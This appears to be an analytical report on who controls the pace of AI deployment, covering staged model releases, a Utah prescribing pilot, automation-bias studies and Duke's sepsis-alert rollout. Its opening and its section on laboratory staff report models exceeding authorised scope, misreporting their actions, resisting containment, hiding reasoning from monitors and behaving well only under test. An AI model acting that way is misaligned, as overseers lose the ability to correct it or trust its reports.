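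In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, after researchers raised concerns in internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope its users had authorised and at reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

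These faults matter particularly for practitioner control because a ward can vote to hold back a tool only if its staff can see what the tool gets wrong. They lose that evidence when a model misreports its own actions. Here the developer's tests protected practitioners from a fault they would have struggled to find themselves.

### Access for chosen practitioners

Anthropic has released its strongest models in stages, starting with selected customers. In April 2026 it opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to about 50 partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that they included large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, and that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic initially considered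 no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has filters that block requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the versions from November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has the filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations that the company has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, through one programme for security teams or another for life scientists. By default, Anthropic also keeps these organisations' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

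Some practitioners get the most capable version, and in April they got it before the public had anything similar. But Anthropic chooses them by asking customers who they are and what they want the model for, after testing the model inside the company. A security analyst whose employer is approved can decide how much to use Mythos in her own work, though she has no vote on which organisations get access next or when Anthropic removes a filter from the public version.

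It is not obvious that practitioners at the approved firms should decide when others get access, because those firms have a commercial reason to keep their rivals waiting. The people with the most to lose from a leak or a careless approval run systems that an attacker could break into with the model's help, and many of them will never apply for access.

Approved users don't control when access is withdrawn either. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* records that in June 2026, about a week after Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both under export-control rules. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, once the government had agreed. A hospital that relied on either model for network security would have had to manage without it in the meantime.

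### A schedule approved by a state

In October 2026 Utah approved a schedule for removing human checks on an AI that prescribes acne medication. Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts a year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other pilots that began at the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy plans.

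*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a service with three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them for patients 101 to 500, and checks a weekly sample after that.

Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 200, and the physician recognises every one. The chance of catching at least one is then 39 percent in the first 100 patients and 92 percent in the first 500. If the AI makes a harmful choice for only one patient in 1,000, the chances fall to 10 and 39 percent. A physician who later reviewed 20 prescriptions a week would see the more common fault about one week in ten. The first stage can therefore catch a frequent fault but could easily miss a rare one. That may be enough for acne creams, where a bad choice usually means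 a rash and the patient can stop using the cream, but the same schedule would be weak protection for blood thinners.

Utah could slow the pilot, because the AI prescribes with the state's permission. The company could also slow it by keeping full physician approval beyond the 100th patient, just as a firm under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed cap may go slower than the cap allows. The reviewing physician can override the AI in the first stage and report a bad pattern later. But the stages change at a fixed number of patients, without a vote from the physician. Reporting a problem could be awkward if the physician also works for the company.

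Other Utah doctors who treat acne can only complain to the state or warn their patients. They would lose business if the service succeeded, so the state had some reason not to let them decide. But the state could have let the reviewing physician delay the next stage without giving anyone a veto. A few weeks' wait for an acne cream would have done little harm.

### Laboratory staff

Employees of AI companies are practitioners too. They use unreleased models in their own programming and research and read the records of what those models did, so they can see failures long before a hospital could. If people close to the work should set the pace, these employees have a strong claim to set it first.

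*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said that these models had been hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

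An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But many staff own shares that gain value when a release succeeds. Koh and Sanguanmoo's reasoning about companies also applies to staff, so their hesitation is better evidence of danger when they would profit from speed.

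These employees have more power over research than over release. At OpenAI, research teams can pause a job after an alert, as described above. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over disclosure. Before a release, staff can run the tests and raise concerns, as researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra, but the leadership decides whether to go ahead.

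Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. That would prevent misuse by outsiders. It would also make laboratory staff the only practitioners working with those models, and few people outside the company could notice a fault. The July accident at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI, supports Anthropic's point that an internal model can still do harm.

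### What staging adds to testing

Some writers on AI safety doubt that staged release achieves much. They argue that a slow start teaches a developer little if it already has tests that reliably bring out a model's dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, and watches for misuse after release. Most new models are also only slightly more capable than those already on sale, so a staged release has little disruption to reduce. The sceptics make an exception for models with public weights, which the developer can't take back.

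In the earlier ward example, a pilot that catches any fault is worth running only if q, the probability of a fault, is above 9 percent, so tests that bring q down to 2 percent would make it unnecessary. But that example assumed that a fault does ten times as much harm as a sound tool does good, which suits a sepsis tool better than a model that can write cyberattacks. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit, a pilot would be worth running whenever q exceeded about 0.1 percent, and a developer would have to be about 99.9 percent sure after testing that the model had no fault to justify skipping it.

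Evidence from July 2026 suggests that the tests are not that good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited trial in which staff used a model trained for long tasks in their real work. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and gave users more control over the model.

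Testing is also difficult because models that recognise a test may behave well only while it lasts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and describes methods besides fixed tests, including monitoring staff use and simulating deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before any run of frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The company describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has not yet reached.

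GPT-6.1 Astra provides evidence for both sides. This minor update turned out worse than its predecessor, so small steps in capability are not always safe. But ordinary testing revealed the fault before any customer used the model, as the sceptics would expect from a good risk assessment.

### Why developers may test too little

A developer may have too little reason to run a limited release, even if it would be informative. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can release an AI product to everyone or beta test it on a limited group first. They distinguish harm to users from harm to everybody else. Users who expect to be harmed will pay less, so the developer has to take that harm into account. Harm to other people grows with the number of users but does not lower the price.

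Suppose a user values the product at 10 and expects it to do her 2 units of harm, so she will pay up to 8. If her use also does 9 units of harm to other people, society loses 1 unit for each user while the developer earns 8. The model assumes that developers are more optimistic than society, so even a conscientious developer might release the product. If the developer believes the harm to others is only 3, it will see the product as beneficial.

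In this model, a tax on harm does not make an optimistic developer cautious enough, because one that expects little harm also expects to pay little tax. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, which it cannot observe.

The case for small trials is stronger in Guerreiro and colleagues' model than in Gans's, where the chance of discovery rises only in proportion to adoption. In their model, μ users reveal the risks with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which discovery is certain and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, 100 users give a 10 percent chance of discovery and 2,500 give 50 percent. The first users add the most to the chance of discovery, so a small beta test can be well worth running.

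They now cite Project Glasswing as an example of a firm restricting its own product to learn about risks to society, which many people thought implausible when the paper was first presented. Glasswing weakens any claim that developers never hold back, but it doesn't contradict the model, in which they hold back less than they should. The model assumes that developers are optimistic, though some employees told Mills that their executives underrate the risks.

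They propose a regulator that decides first whether to require a beta test and then whether to allow full release. Financial regulators already use something similar, called "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have copied the idea. Utah's pilot has the first of these two steps. For the second, a regulator would need to know what the physicians found among the first 100 patients before letting the company continue.

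## How well do professionals catch AI errors?

Ward staff can hold back a faulty tool only if one of them notices the fault. Hospitals already rely on people to check AI output, but AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, warns that people do not always review it well or consistently. Researchers have tested how well people catch AI errors mostly by planting errors in the advice given to doctors and counting how many they miss. These experiments help test two of the claims behind practitioner control, that practitioners notice AI's errors and that they act on them, but none let participants decide how fast a tool would spread.

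### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, which included judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Half the physicians were offered the model's own advice, while the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

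The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the advice did no damage in the three cases without errors, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap comes from help that the group with flawed advice didn't get. The trial cannot show whether flawed advice leaves doctors worse off than working alone, which a hospital would want to know before switching a tool off.

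Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, objected that bad information from any source lowers accuracy, so the result may not be specific to AI. Other experiments give mixed results on whether advice has more influence when people think it comes from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and wrong advice did similar harm under either label. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice from another clinician.

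The objection matters less for deployment than for psychology, because a faulty tool can give the same wrong advice on all 20 wards at once, whereas a doctor passes a mistaken idea on to the colleagues who ask her.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to daily work. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75 percent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

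A physician in that experiment therefore had a 25 to 35 percent chance of correcting any one error. But when a tool keeps making the same mistake, staff have several chances to notice it. If they catch each error 30 percent of the time, independently, they have a 76 percent chance of catching at least one error in four. So staff can miss most of a tool's errors and still discover that the tool is faulty, provided that whoever catches an error reports it instead of quietly fixing it.

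Experience only partly helps professionals catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of tools in clinical use.

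Readers also find it hard to notice what a tool leaves out. Sánchez describes a second study, in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. Because the same readers worked both ways, the drop shows that the tool made them worse on those cases. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes.

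An AI tool that helps most patients can be worth using even if it makes its users less alert to the cases it misses. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

### Warnings, and who answers first

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy score averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95 percent confidence interval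 ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small.

The trial shows that physicians can act on a warning. It is weaker evidence on whether they would have found the errors themselves, because the warning came from other AI models. It may also overstate how well the method works. The other models probably would not have made the planted errors, but models trained on similar data might share a genuine error, and the physician would then get a green light instead of a warning.

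Another remedy is to make the doctor answer before the AI does. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time. Some physicians answered first and then saw its suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, and AI advice raised that by 21.5 percentage points.

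Wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy. Zewe concludes in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. Another explanation for part of the result is that the physicians named the right disease only one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose. The 320 medical students who took the same test deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did, which suggests that a pilot ward staffed mainly by newcomers would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

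The order of answers did affect deference. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first with a written explanation from a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight versions of the test, so 19 points is about four people per version. Final accuracy also did not depend on the order. For the sepsis tool, answering first would mean completing the checklist before looking at the score.

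### Learning from outcomes

A doctor who misses individual errors might still learn from what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. In the first, 105 physicians each decided whether to give an unproven drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, and immediately learned whether each patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

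The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. They later rated its effectiveness out of 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still rated it 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the correct rating was zero.

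Part of the difficulty is that the physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, each physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the second, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, so a simple tally would have been enough to rule out a strong effect.

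The patients and their disease were invented, and nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels might have been a reasonable response to uncertainty. In the first experiment, they also found that physicians who thought the AI was less reliable followed its labels about as closely as the others did. A ward committee of AI sceptics would not necessarily spot more faults, though a committee with a table of outcomes would have information that these physicians lacked.

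### Consultants, programmers and lawyers

Professionals outside medicine also miss AI errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed one business problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong, and consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than consultants without. Unlike the Pakistani trial, this experiment compared people who used AI with people who worked without it, so it shows that access to a capable model can make skilled workers perform worse on tasks the model handles badly.

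In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The same year, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Looking up any of those decisions would have exposed the problem.

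### Faults that practitioners found

Other studies show practitioners finding problems that developers' tests had missed. Beede and colleagues (2020) followed a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina as 11 clinics in Thailand began to use it. The system had done very well on stored images, but those tests could not reveal the problems that arose in the clinics. There, it refused to grade 21 percent of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months because their quality was too low. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms that were not dark enough, and they could see that some of the rejected images were readable. They also found that slow internet connections delayed results while patients waited.

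A similar gap exists in programming. A widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, marks an AI's change to software as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected about half of the passing changes they reviewed. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

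*For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, though omissions remained hard to spot. A clinician who has just heard the conversation can compare the note with her memory of it. The Thai nurses could look at the photograph, and the maintainers knew the rest of the code. The physicians in the planted-error trials had only a written case, so they had to work out the diagnosis again to check the advice. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI helps doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls it an untested hypothesis.

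Checking takes time, however. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones, using a set of responses they had developed with health professionals. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Physicians might spend longer editing the drafts than writing replies themselves. A developer that counts only how many drafts doctors send would miss this extra time, but the doctors would notice it, just as Politico's journalists noticed errors in their employer's AI tools.

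### Rejecting good advice

Practitioners also err by ignoring correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined doctors looking for signs of cancer in the gullet. They disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 percent of cases, and the experienced doctors were especially reluctant to trust it. Sánchez also reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 paper in *Science* in which a newer model did better than physicians on several reasoning tasks.

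Overriding an AI by reflex does more harm the more accurate the AI is. This is a problem for a ward that sets the pace of deployment by reviewing the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool is wrong in eight cases out of 100 and the ward's doctors, working alone, would be wrong in 20. A meeting that reviewed the tool's errors would treat those eight as reasons to slow down, without considering the 20 errors the doctors would have made on their own. To judge the tool fairly, staff would have to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, at least for a sample of patients.

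### Skill loss

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that people need to catch its errors. Sánchez found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of four Polish colonoscopy centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

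A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last rate was not clearly different from their starting rate.

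The Norwegian result is less conclusive than its size suggests. The researchers wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 percent, which requires about 1,375 procedures in each phase by the standard formula. They planned 688 for each of the two experience groups, so they would reach that number only by combining the groups. The experienced doctors' results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a fall of about five percentage points is still possible. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with AI did better afterwards without it, though the study included only six doctors.

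Professionals who learn a skill with AI may be less able to catch its errors than those who learned the skill without it. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill programmers need to find an AI's mistakes.

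If skills fade, the power to stop a tool is less useful, because staff on a ward that switches it off will find less than they used to. Skill loss would also make adoption only partly reversible, which in Gans's model is a reason to deploy less widely at first. A hospital can guard against this by having staff do some cases without the tool, which would also provide a comparison group for measuring the tool's effects.

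### What one caseload can reveal

Even a perfectly attentive clinician cannot see some faults. Suppose a tool raises the rate of some harm from 2 percent of patients to 3 percent. A clinician with 400 patients a year would expect 12 harms instead of 8. But even if the tool had changed nothing, she would see 12 or more by chance about 11 percent of the time. She could wait for 14 before raising the alarm, which would limit false alarms to about 3 percent, but she would then notice the real increase less than a third of the time. These figures assume she knows that the old rate was exactly 2 percent.

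Statisticians use a standard formula for the number of patients, n, that a study needs in each of two groups, one with the tool and one without:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2 and 3 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 patients per group. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

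| Rate of harm without and with the tool | Patients needed per group | Time for one clinician to see one group, at 400 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% | 45 | 6 weeks |
| 2% and 10% | 135 | 4 months |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 3 years |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | Nearly 10 years |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 59 years |

Twenty clinicians who pooled their records could detect the rise from 2 to 3 percent by comparing about six months of patients before the tool with six months after. Real effects are often this small. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found that, across 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors detected adenomas in 29.5 percent of those done with AI and 27.3 percent of those done without. By the formula, detecting a difference of that size takes about 6,700 colonoscopies in each group, so no single doctor could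 have learned from her own patients that the software helped.

Anyone pooling data also has to keep separate the groups of patients who may be affected differently. If the harm rises from 2 to 3 percent only among a tenth of patients, the overall rate moves from 2 to 2.1 percent, and a hospital that looked only at the total would need about 315,000 patients per group to detect the increase. If it analysed that tenth separately, it would need 38,000 per group, which would include the 3,800 it needs from that tenth.

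Even separate counts fail if they measure the wrong thing. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picked patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, it passed over many of them. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A doctor who saw one patient left off the list had no way to know about the pattern.

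A single practitioner can find a fault in the tool when one case reveals it, such as a dose ten times too high or a citation to a court decision that does not exist. Such errors almost never happen without the tool, so one is enough to justify stopping to ask questions. Pooled data are needed when the tool makes a common harm slightly more common, when its errors fall on a small group of patients, or when the harm appears later, somewhere the practitioner does not work.

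The faults in Epic's sepsis model were large enough for a ward to detect, but individual clinicians could easily miss them. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before researchers ran the outside test in which it ranked patients so poorly. That test covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Suppose a ward had expected the model to catch 80 percent of cases and decided to complain if it caught five or fewer of the first ten. At the model's true rate of 33 percent, the ward would have complained 93 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if the model had worked as expected. A ward with 50 sepsis cases a year would see ten in about ten weeks. But it would have needed a list of every patient who turned out to have sepsis, including those diagnosed only after a transfer to intensive care.

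## What happened when clinicians led the rollout of medical AI?

Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders tested it. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, instead spent three years on a sepsis model that its own frontline clinicians had proposed. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, repeatedly adjusted an AI adviser in response to clinicians' complaints. In Britain, researchers gave general practices an AI stethoscope and let doctors decide when to use it. These projects give evidence on whether staff notice a tool's problems, whether anyone acts on what they notice, and what patients lose when adoption is slow, but none of them compared practitioner control with management control.

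### The usual stages

A careful clinical rollout usually starts with a silent trial. The hospital then shows the output to a limited group of staff, compares patients treated with and without the tool, and keeps monitoring it after wider deployment. A silent trial can test a model's accuracy, whether data arrive on time, and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*.

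| Stage | What it tests | Who held the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Whether the model works on live data, and how many alerts it would send | At Duke, clinical leaders, who checked the alert threshold against 50 high-risk cases |
| Limited live use | Whether staff use the output and whether it fits their work | At Duke, a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders; at Penda, its managers |
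| Comparative study | Whether patients do better than they would without the tool | Researchers and an ethics committee; in Penda's 2026 trial, an independent board could also recommend stopping |
| Monitoring | Whether performance slips later | At Duke, the same committee, using weekly reports |

Running a model live can expose faults that don't show up in tests on old records. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that a model may depend on information that is in those records but that staff would not yet have entered when the model makes its prediction. For example, a model that runs at admission can't use a diagnosis code that staff enter at discharge.

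Campanella and colleagues cite a review, led by Adelaide University researchers and published in Nature Health, that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), silent trials have no formal guidelines, and hospitals run them very differently. Some of the trials used measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Without guidelines, whoever runs a silent trial can also decide what counts as passing it. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants silent trials to be mandatory. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) had called the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap.

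Comparative studies are much rarer than approvals. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices that American regulators had authorised by December 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). Neither Duke's nor Penda's tool went through device approval. Duke's team worked with officials to make sure its tool counted as decision support instead of a diagnostic device, and Kenya's regulator decided that Penda's fell outside its remit. The organisations therefore controlled almost every approval step themselves.

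### Sepsis Watch

In October 2015, frontline clinicians at Duke proposed a project to detect sepsis earlier. Senior leaders backed it, and work began in April 2016. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project became Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates every emergency patient's risk of sepsis once an hour.

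An earlier alert system at Duke had worn staff out with alarms and had not improved patients' outcomes. The clinicians on the project therefore sent the new alerts to the rapid response nurses, an experienced team that helps with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, rather than to doctors and nurses at the bedside. One of these nurses carries a tablet that lists everyone in the emergency department. When the model flags a patient, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the doctor in charge. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse checks that the right tests and drugs follow within three and six hours.

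Clinicians also chose the criteria and time windows that define sepsis for the software. Clinical leaders cared more about avoiding false alarms than about being able to explain each score, so the engineers gave up some transparency for accuracy. The team capped high-risk alerts at four an hour because a single nurse had to handle them. Designers met with the nurses repeatedly. The first version had a "snooze" button that took a patient off the screen for 12 hours. The second version, in January 2019, removed the button so that every patient stayed visible. The frontline nurses and the governance committee both approved that update before it went live.

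The nurses' approval is the clearest example in this history of practitioners having the power to block a decision, although that power applied to a change to the software and not to its spread. Practitioners also corrected a fault in the workflow after launch. The rapid response nurse had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, but the team found that messages needed to go straight to the bedside nurse.

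Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018, three years after the proposal. It had taken about 8,000 staff hours, not counting the work of students and trainees. In the last four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the rapid response nurses and the emergency doctors, who had rarely dealt with each other. Clinicians promoted the tool to their colleagues, while the statisticians and developers mostly stayed away. The team never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. It did show staff how well the model performed, but staff who are meant to help decide how fast AI is deployed should probably be told when a tool uses it.

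The silent trial took only three months of the three years, and design and development took most of the rest. At the 2018 rate, about 690 patients develop sepsis in that emergency department in three months. If the tool prevented one death for every 100 of them, the three-month delay led to about seven deaths. Skipping the trial might have avoided those deaths, but the hospital could also have launched something like the kidney model, which did no better than chance on live cases.

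In Duke's silent trial, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases three days after the event. They could judge whether the alerts were reasonable, but they couldn't find patients the model had failed to flag because they reviewed only flagged patients. The weekly reports after launch also left out missed cases. They listed the number of alerts, how long patients waited for a decision, and how often staff completed the recommended treatment on time.

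Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patients did better. Before the launch, 51 percent of patients with sepsis received the recommended antibiotics and tests within three hours, and 8.9 percent died in hospital. The team planned to compare these figures with those after the launch. It decided against randomising, partly because the trained nurses could have influenced the care of patients in a comparison group. Its main measure was whether staff gave the recommended treatment on time, and deaths were a secondary measure. By the formula in the previous section, confirming a fall in the death rate from 8.9 to 7 percent would take about 3,300 patients in each period, or 14 months of cases before the launch and 14 months after.

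Duke extended Sepsis Watch to its two community hospitals in June 2019, seven months after the launch and before the analysis of patients' outcomes was finished. The most important decision in this careful, clinician-designed rollout was therefore based on evidence about the process of care.

### Who does the work and who benefits

Between January and April 2019, members of the Duke team interviewed eight of the rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two groups had quite different opinions of the tool. The nurses thought it was accurate, easy to use and better than earlier alert systems. Several enjoyed the detective work, and one preferred it to "putting out fires on the unit".

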